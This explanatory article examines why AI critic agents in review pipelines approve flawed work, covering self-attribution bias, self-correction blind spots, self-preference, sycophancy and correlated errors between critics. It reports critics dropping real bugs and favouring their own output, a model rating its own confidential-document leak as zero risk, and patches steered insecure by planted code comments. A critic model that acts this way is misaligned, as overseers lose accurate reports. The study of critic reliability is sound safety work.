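# Contrarian second-pass review for AI critic agents, and how to detect a critic that has stopped disagreeing

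## What a critic agent does and what its silence means

A critic agent is a language model in an AI pipeline that looks for faults in a piece of work before anyone relies on it. The work may be code, a reply to a customer, or a synthesis, which combines several sources into one conclusion. The producer is the model or agent that wrote the work. Producer and critic may be different models or the same model in two roles. The critic either approves the work or returns a list of objections, each a specific claim that something in the work is wrong or unsupported.

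Such a pipeline already runs in Microsoft 365 Copilot's report-writing agent. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced it in March 2026. One model researches and drafts a report, and a second looks for weak sources, gaps and ungrounded claims, then produces an improved version. Microsoft's support page says that GPT writes and Claude reviews. In the company's own test on 100 research tasks, the reviewed reports beat the single-model ones by 2.58 points on factual accuracy and by a larger margin on breadth. A critic can therefore be worth adding, but it is less clear what to conclude when it raises no objections.

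In a simpler pipeline, a producer reads forty papers on whether short tutoring sessions raise pupils' maths scores and writes a synthesis concluding that they do. A critic reads the synthesis once and approves it. The person who commissioned the work wants more assurance and orders a second pass, which is another review of work a critic has already reviewed. This time the critic gets a contrarian brief, an instruction to argue against the work or the first critic's verdict. The critic may return good objections, bad ones, or none.

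AI-written literature syntheses do contain errors worth catching. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM synthesized the same 102 articles on a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. Two specialists, who did not know which tool had written what, found the syntheses largely accurate. But one contained a claim of "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade claims of consensus that the sources did not demonstrate. NotebookLM attributed to an article a sentence that came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. Another synthesis described a warm air current as bringing cooler air.

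### Four causes of "no objections"

When a critic approves the tutoring synthesis, there are four possible explanations: the work is sound, the critic cannot see the flaw, the critic saw the flaw and conceded, or the pipeline dropped the objection before the final report. (All four assume that a review took place. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running on the model glm-5.2, that delivered its work with "To be filled in Stage F" still sitting in the review fields.)

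A critic may be silent because the work is sound, but this is hard to confirm. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields, and secretly mixed in claims whose status the researchers already knew. Working unaided, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. A human reader's agreement with the critic is therefore some evidence that the work is sound, but not enough to confirm it.

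A critic may miss a flaw because it never received the material that would expose it. Suppose six of the forty tutoring papers found no effect and the synthesis leaves them out. A critic that reads only the synthesis cannot notice the omission. Some designers deliberately withhold sources. In the pipeline that *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes, the critic has no access to the source documents and judges the draft on its clarity, coherence and logic. Limited access can make a critic much less accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an experiment by Luo and colleagues on auditing AI-produced research for hidden methodological failures. Auditors with only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when they also had the files from the research process.

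Critics have trouble spotting omissions even when they have the whole document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had the papers reviewed by models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and by two commercial review tools. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Checking against sources also fails when the sources are wrong. One of the weather syntheses described the air layer as moist, repeating a mistake in several of the 102 articles. A critic may also share the producer's blind spots or favour work that resembles its own.

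Concession is a different failure, because the critic finds the flaw but then drops it. An engineer at the AI developer Anthropic reported in March 2026 that, in early runs of an application-building pipeline, the evaluating model identified legitimate problems, then convinced itself they were minor and approved the work, although nobody had argued with it. Other critics concede to an opponent. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), two instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed a code change. One approved it, and the other raised a bug that the researchers later confirmed by hand. The first responded with a confident rebuttal that cited no code, the second withdrew its objection, and the final review omitted the bug. In a contrarian second pass on the tutoring synthesis, the critic could likewise raise a correct objection and then abandon it.

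The last cause lies in the software around the critic. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, together with its built-in judge. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the pass/fail gate failed none of the 220. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks, so the judge's notes could not affect it. The scoring form made things worse because it had boxes for intent, brand voice and personalisation but none for a mishandled order. Of 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, 113 were filed under "brand voice". Some of the notes may have been mistaken, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in one batch of 100 conversations, all of which the gate had passed.

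A review loop can also end while the critic still objects. In the research system *SciDER* (2026), the critic returns PASS or REVISE, and the loop stops at a PASS or when the retries run out (two by default). If the critic returns REVISE on the final attempt, the loop ends with the objection unresolved, and the stopping rule doesn't require the system to report it to the reader.

These cases can all look like the same approval to the person reading the tutoring synthesis, but they need different fixes. A contrarian brief might help with a critic that gives up too easily, but it will not supply six missing papers or connect a judge's notes to a gate.

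### How much an approval is worth

The causes explain where silence comes from. How far it should change anyone's mind depends on two rates. The hit rate, $h$, is the share of flawed pieces of work to which a critic objects. The false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of sound pieces to which it objects. If $p$ is the share of work that is flawed before any review, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a piece is flawed after the critic has stayed silent:

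$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 syntheses like the tutoring one are flawed. An active critic with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 objects to 210 of the flawed ones and 140 of the sound ones. It stays silent on the other 650, of which 90 are flawed, so its silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 14%. A nearly inactive critic, with rates of 0.05 and 0.02, stays silent on 971 syntheses, of which 285 are flawed, so its silence only lowers the chance of a flaw to about 29%.

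| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.70 | 0.20 | 14% | 60% |
| Nearly inactive | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 52% |
| Always objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | never silent | 30% |

As the bottom row shows, making a silent critic object more often does not necessarily make it more useful. A critic that objects to everything catches every flawed synthesis, but its objections don't change the probability that a synthesis is flawed. Whenever a critic objects to flawed and sound syntheses at the same rate, neither its silence nor its objections carry any information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the opposite extreme, where a judge labels every response correct and the producer gets a perfect score whatever its true accuracy.

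*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) condenses this into one number, Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. If one producer's work is flawed ten percentage points more often than another's, the critic's objection rates for the two will differ by J times ten points. That difference is five points for the active critic. For the nearly inactive one it is 0.3 points, which would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

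But J alone does not determine how strongly silence indicates sound work, because that depends on the ratio of $1-h$ to $1-f$. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. When each recommendation came with a long account of how thoroughly the assistant had verified it, Qwen3-Next-80B caught every planted error but also rejected up to 98% of the correct recommendations. At that extreme its J is about 0.02, slightly below even the nearly inactive critic's. Its rare approvals would still be strong evidence of sound work, but its objections would be very weak evidence of a flaw, raising a 30% chance of one by less than one percentage point.

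Sometimes nobody can tell whether a critic is judging quality or rejecting everything. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 write two research papers with help from a reviewing subagent. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance. Human experts also rejected both papers, so its verdicts were right. But the sample included no good paper, so the researchers could not tell whether the subagent would have accepted one.

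Measured rates vary widely with the task. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge feedback on students' programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid. By the formula, a hit rate of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04 mean that approval lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 25%. In the restaurant test, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 missed so few errors that their approval would lower the same 30% to a few per cent. That test was easy in one important way, because the model always had the review that exposed the error in front of it. A critic checking a forty-paper synthesis seldom has such evidence in front of it, so the restaurant figures are probably too optimistic for that task.

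By the same arithmetic, how much a silent second pass adds depends on how much the two critics' errors overlap. If the contrarian critic had the active critic's rates but its misses were unrelated, silence from both would lower the chance of a flaw from 14% to about 6%. If it missed exactly the same flaws and raised the same false alarms, the chance would stay at 14%.

### Counting errors instead of reviews

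Hit and false-alarm rates count whole pieces of work. Many studies count individual errors, and use three other measures. Suppose the tutoring synthesis contains five errors and the critic raises four objections, two of them right. Precision is the share of objections that are right, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of errors found, 2 out of 5, or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

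$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 + 0.4} \approx 0.44$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A critic that raised a single correct objection would have perfect precision and 20% recall, for an F1 of 33%.

Actual scores can be low. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of thirty pieces of work (documents, scripts and code) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. In a fresh session, without the conversation history from producing the work, the model raised an average of 4.5 objections per piece, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Average F1 was 28.6%. The scoring treated every unmatched objection as wrong, so identifying a real error that Song hadn't planted would have lowered the critic's score.

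A critic with a recall that low can still have a high hit rate, since a single objection to a flawed piece counts as a hit, even if the objection is mistaken. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the reasons for the objections, and found that 98.1% of the hits named the requirement the recommendation had violated. Every piece of work in Song's and Litvak's experiments contained planted errors, so they give no false-alarm rate. Litvak found that GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors, but this is a recall figure and cannot go into the formula for the value of an approval. The formula also requires the share of sound papers that GPT-5.5 objects to.

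## Why a critic tends to approve its own work

Many pipelines use one model as both producer and critic. The simplest design has the model write something and then asks it, in the same conversation, whether the result is good. This is easy to build and needs little extra computation, because the model can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation, but the critic tends to be lenient. There are four main explanations: models rate work more favourably when it appears as their own reply, they often leave errors in their own text that they would fix in someone else's, they prefer the kind of answer they write themselves, and their training rewards agreement. Experiments have isolated the first two effects, although their causes are less certain. The third is real but probably smaller than first measured. The fourth is mostly inferred from how developers train models.

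Several of the experiments rely on the role labels in a chat. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled as either the user's or the model's own (usually "assistant"). Researchers can therefore present the same code to a critic either as something it has just written or as something a user has pasted in.

### Work that appears in the critic's own reply

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate work in three conditions. In the same-turn condition, the model writes the work and rates it in one reply. In the previous-turn condition, the work is in an earlier reply by the model, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline condition, the work is in the user's message in a fresh session. Self-attribution bias is how much more favourably a model rates work in its own reply than in the fresh session. The models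 included Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (the paper counts ten models but lists eleven).

The main experiments used four datasets. In one, models wrote patches for real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated their correctness from 0 to 10, while the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code, disguised as maintainers' notes, that steered models towards insecure patches. The models then rated the security risk and said whether to approve the patch. The other two datasets were for agents that operate a computer. One had 200 ready-made scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and the other simulated a company in which the model could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

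The SWE-bench patches show how well the ratings separate good work from bad. The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If someone picks one passing patch and one failing patch at random, AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In a fresh session the critic scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition, so the critic went from misordering about one pair in 100 to misordering eight or eleven. (It is unclear whose scores these are. The paper's text attributes them to Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of the matching figure describes GPT-5 rating its own code.)

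The ratings became worse at separating passing patches from failing ones because the failing patches' ratings rose more. If every rating had risen by the same amount, a stricter pass mark would have cancelled the effect. In one of the insecure-code settings, self-attribution also made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted comments.

A shift of that size could make the critic's approvals much less reliable. Suppose 30% of patches are unsafe, and the critic wrongly approves 5% of the unsafe ones in a fresh session but 25% in its own conversation, while wrongly flagging 20% of safe patches in both. The chance that an approved patch is unsafe then rises from about 3% to about 12%, by the formula for the value of silence.

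Some individual ratings changed much more. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh session, but at 0 when the same leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a follow-up question is just a worse way to ask for a rating by placing one model's code in another model's reply, as if the second had written it. In the coding tasks the bias then shrank and often vanished, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. The strongest bias therefore appears on-policy, when a model judges output it has just generated, and a test on ready-made examples can miss it. Results outside coding were mixed. The models had not generated the 200 computer-use scenarios, yet ratings still shifted in the models' favour. With essays that the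 models had not written, seven of ten models became harsher on average when the essay appeared as their own.

Telling a model who wrote the work had much less effect. When the researchers presented the same insecure patch in fresh sessions as the model's own, as another model's, or with no author named, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 did not consistently improve on the insecure-code task as its reasoning budget grew, although longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases.

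I'm fairly confident that where the work appears in the conversation changes the rating, since little else differs between the conditions. It's less clear why the effect is stronger for a model's own output. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own answers, but they didn't isolate a mechanism. Their conversations were also short, and there appears to be no published replication on models from late 2026.

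### Errors that a model fixes only when they are someone else's

A critic's leniency might also come from a narrower failure, in which the model has the knowledge to fix an error but does not use it on its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the wrong answer stands in the model's own reply and the model continues writing from there. In the other, the same wrong answer stands in the user's message. If the model fixes only the user's version, it cannot be short of knowledge. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

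$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

The errors came from three sources: trivial questions such as 1 + 1, school maths problems with mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1, and harder problems with real mistakes from model-written solutions. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. Across 14 open-weight models without a reasoning mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5% over all three sets.

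Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no further training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently could already correct themselves but needed a cue to do so. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the 89.3% does not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five widely used collections of example conversations, the median example contains none of the words that usually introduce corrections, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hold on". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Its blind spot fell from 83–97%, depending on the problem set, to 9–35%. The model improved on mathematics even though almost all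 of the training examples came from other subjects, so it had probably learned a general habit of correction. This is good evidence that training can reduce the blind spot, but weaker evidence that missing corrections caused it in all 14 models, because the training could have worked even if the blind spot had another cause.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own replies. Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning switched on, but only 4.5% with it off. This seems to conflict with the finding that extra reasoning did not eliminate self-attribution bias. One possible explanation is that Tsui planted the errors, whereas self-attribution bias is strongest on work the model produced itself. A model might recover from a planted arithmetic slip and still overrate its own patch.

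A separate experiment supports the role of the message label. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. They then repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, using nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In ten combinations, at least one of these outside labels significantly raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the gain did not come just from pointing at the error. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help, and lowered one model's rate from 16.7% to 3.3%.

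In many of the failures, the model had worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. This matters because a critic's job is to report errors, and a model can detect a wrong step, work around it and still return no objection. The sizes of the gains call for some caution, though, because each combination used only 30 tasks, and the researchers chose tasks on which the model had already failed to correct itself.

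Chen and colleagues conclude that the role label causes the correction and that "Wait" is incidental. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because they put "Wait" in front of a claim in a user message, where the label had already changed. Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own reply, where the label stayed the same, and it still helped the model correct errors. Tsui also found a pattern in the internal activity of two small models that distinguishes the user's text from the model's own. Shifting that pattern towards "user" made the models correct more errors, but adding "Wait" barely changed the pattern, so correction probably has at least two mechanisms.

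The effect may be much smaller for errors that models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%, so they had the knowledge to fix at least that share, but the rest may have been too hard for them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction, after finding that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected themselves 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. Song expected a fresh session to help partly because it turns the model's own output into outside input, but did not measure the blind spot. On Tsui's figures, that change alone would lead to the correction of only a minority of natural errors, at least in small models.

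### A spectral model of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If $h_t$ is the state after $t$ tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), the effect of a disturbance after $T$ tokens is found by multiplying together the effects of the single steps:

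$$F_T = J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_2 \, J_1$$

Each $J_t$ is the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$, so it describes how a small change in one state alters the next. The spectral radius $\rho(F_T)$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of $F_T$. Roughly, disturbances fade if it is below 1 and persist or grow otherwise. According to the central theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho(F_T) \geq 1$. The idea is that a growing error also shifts the model's later predictions, so the error no longer looks wrong.

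The theorem assumes that each step changes the state by a bounded amount, that $F_T$ has a single leading eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous token's state plus an update. The last assumption does not describe a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers apply such updates from layer to layer within one token, and later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention. The proof also treats the model's own error as a disturbance of its state and an outside error as fixed text. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text inserted by the experimenter, so the experiment lacks the difference that the proof relies on.

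The account of "Wait" has further problems. Petrova and Vejsiu give a correction word a strength $\kappa$ and state that it works only if

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho(F_T)}{1+\rho(F_T)}$$

But the algebra in their proof yields the opposite inequality. The threshold is also zero or negative whenever $\rho \geq 1$, which is where the theory places the blind spot, and they acknowledge that it is vacuous there. They check the "Wait" result at $\rho = 0.95$, where their theorem implies there is no blind spot to remove.

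In their measurements, the two conventionally trained text models have $\rho$ of 1.22 and 1.31 and blind spots above 60%, while the two reasoning models have $\rho$ below 1 and blind spots below 10%. But these pairs also differ in training, so Tsui's explanation fits the results equally well. The tables are also hard to reconcile. One gives an unassisted blind spot of 64.5% across the four models, the same figure as Tsui's average for 14, but the individual rates in another table average about 36%. So far, the spectral model is a weak hypothesis about the blind spot.

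### A preference for the kind of answer it writes

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, describe two proposed mechanisms. One is recognition: Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models which were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. The other is familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues argued in the same year that models favour text with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text of $N$ tokens is to a model:

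$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Text has low perplexity when the model gives each token a high probability given the tokens before it. A model's own output usually has low perplexity, so a bias toward familiar text would favour that output even if the model never recognised it as its own.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Researchers can deal with this by looking only at cases where the model's answer is wrong, but a model that could not answer a question may also be unable to judge the answers, and may pick its own wrong one more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes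 the judge gave its own wrong answer compared with the replacement.

On average, 89.6% of the measured effect reflected the judges' general difficulty with the questions. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than it chose other models'. So a real preference remains in some models, often the larger ones. However, most of the models in this study are from 2024.

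Newer models also rate their own answers more highly than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. They measured bias as the average rank an answer received from the other seven models minus the rank it received from its own. If the others place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at +2.94.

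Comparing judges on the same answer avoids rewarding or penalising a model for writing well. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones. The other judges also placed them about second on average, so its bias of +0.97 was close to the most it could have shown. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers below most competitors, but still slightly higher than the other judges did. The comparison cannot establish which judge is right, because the doctors' review was incomplete and a model may write and judge by the same standards, some of which may be sound.

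A critic can rank its own work highly without being quick to approve it. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, possibly because it scores everything strictly. A critic that checks one piece of work against a pass mark uses scores, so favoring its own work in rankings may not cause it to miss objections.

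The evidence on why this happens is mixed. In the medical study, revealing the authors' names to the judges reduced the bias by about 8%, which suggests that most of it comes from the answers themselves, perhaps from their style or choice of evidence. Chae and colleagues removed style altogether by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then judge the resulting sets. A simple classifier identified the chooser about half the time, against 10% by chance, so the models had recognisable tastes. Yet when the sets were unlabelled, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the sets' quality and the judges' strictness, and excluded two judges who gave nearly everything the same scores. This is evidence against familiarity as a general explanation, though a taste for certain story elements may be a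 poor substitute for familiar wording.

Labeling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's did raise its score in that study, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had chosen it. This may be compatible with the small effect of stated authorship on code ratings, though the two results seem to conflict. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which would fit within the half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues treated as minor. Labels may also matter more for work such as stories, where no test can settle what is good.

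### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, and training could produce it. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict their choices, and then train the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer agreement to an accurate correction, this process makes agreement more common. A critic trained this way might learn that people usually welcome approval.

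None of the experiments above varied how much training rewarded agreement, and the nearest evidence concerns related habits. Tsui argues that human examples and preferences favour polished answers over ones that make a mistake and then correct it. That could explain why models rarely correct themselves, but preferring polish is different from preferring agreement. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that most chat models trust a user's statements over the assistant's. They describe this as related to sycophancy and note that synthetic training data can reduce sycophancy.

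Sycophancy may make critics more lenient in general, but it does not explain why they are especially lenient towards their own work. A model that defers to the user should be most lenient when a user presents the work, yet models are generally stricter then. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim in about 83% of cases when the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from outside.

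Models can still defer if the prompt encourages it. When the researchers told the same model to treat a stored memory as true and not to verify it, the rate at which it adopted the wrong claim rose from 3.3% to 70%. Presenting a synthesis as settled and asking for a quick check may have a milder version of the same effect. But this effect could reflect training to follow instructions as much as training to agree. To separate the two, researchers would need to take two versions of a model that differ only in how much their training rewarded agreement, and compare their hit and false-alarm rates on the same work.

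## Why a second critic may miss the same errors

Using a fresh session or a different model removes some of the reasons a critic might be lenient towards its own work. But a second critic helps only if it finds errors the first one missed, and language models often make mistakes in the same places.

### The chance that both critics miss an error

Suppose each of two critics misses an error in the tutoring synthesis with probability $m$. Let $X_1$ equal 1 if the first critic misses the error and 0 if it finds it, and define $X_2$ likewise for the second. Both variables have mean $m$ and variance $m(1-m)$. Their product equals 1 only when both critics miss, so the mean of the product is the chance of a joint miss. The correlation between the two, usually written φ for yes-or-no outcomes, is therefore

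$$\varphi = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

and solving for the joint miss gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

If each critic misses 40% of errors ($m = 0.4$), 16% of errors get past both critics at φ = 0 and 35% at φ = 0.8. At φ = 1 they miss the same 40%, so the second critic catches no additional errors.

For critics with different miss rates, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version:

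$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The share of errors that both critics miss cannot exceed the lower of their two miss rates. If the first critic misses 40% of errors, adding a second that misses only 10% leaves at most 10% unfound, however strongly their misses correlate. Adding one that also misses 40%, but independently of the first, leaves 16%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for pairs of models drawn from nine models by seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average φ was 0.39, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If each critic misses 40% of flaws ($m = 0.4$), both would miss 20% to 30% of them across that range, and 25% at the average.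 In the earlier example of two active critics, silence from both would lower the chance of a flaw to about 9.5% if φ were 0.39 for both misses and false alarms, compared with 6% if the critics' errors were unrelated. This is a rough guide, because Kohli's φ covers every kind of wrong label and a critic's misses are only one kind of error.

### What multiple-choice tests can measure

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

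Kim and colleagues then related each pair's agreement to what the models had in common. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and a shared architecture with 7.6. On HELM, the figure for a shared developer was only 2.2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more than two average ones. So replacing a weak second critic with a strong one from another company may remove one source of shared error and add another. The company name can also be a poor guide to whether two models share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

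The 60% cannot go into the joint-miss formula. It describes how alike two models' wrong answers are once both have erred, and the formula needs to know how often they err together. An older measure, error consistency, is closer to this. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that their accuracies alone would produce, then

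$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Correcting for chance matters because two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. When two models are equally accurate, $k$ equals φ.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure, since error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. Their version, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For the chance level, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give the correct option,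 and spread the remainder evenly over the wrong ones. With $n$ options per question,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

CAPA then has the same form as $k$. For example, suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the correct option an average probability of 0.6. The chance level is then 0.413. If their observed agreement is 0.55, CAPA is (0.55 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or about 0.23.

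Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the small Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B right 67%. A model's preference for its own answers can therefore extend to related models, and to unrelated models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

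Neither study establishes how often two critics would overlook the same fault in a synthesis. Nobody hands a critic a list of options, and one tempting wrong option can draw together models that would otherwise have made different mistakes. An error in the answer key makes every correct model look wrong in the same way. (This is probably a minor problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of the answers in a set of numerical estimation questions as suspect, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.)

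Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared failures. Chen (2026) gave current models graduate-level science questions without the answer options in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, and all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. Joint failure was rarer when the options were included, plausibly because in a large pool some model will pick the right letter by luck.

### A judge of a different kind

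A model with a different design might miss different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The paper compared them with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, such as rating an essay or a chatbot's reply against one criterion.

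The test used the 84 graded judgments on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 12 from each of seven datasets. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline accounts for the fact that judges that all mark harshly would often agree anyway. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

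They also simulated a cascade that keeps the decision model's high-confidence verdicts and sends the remaining cases to a language model. Even with the confidence threshold chosen after the fact, cascades with these three fallbacks were never more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

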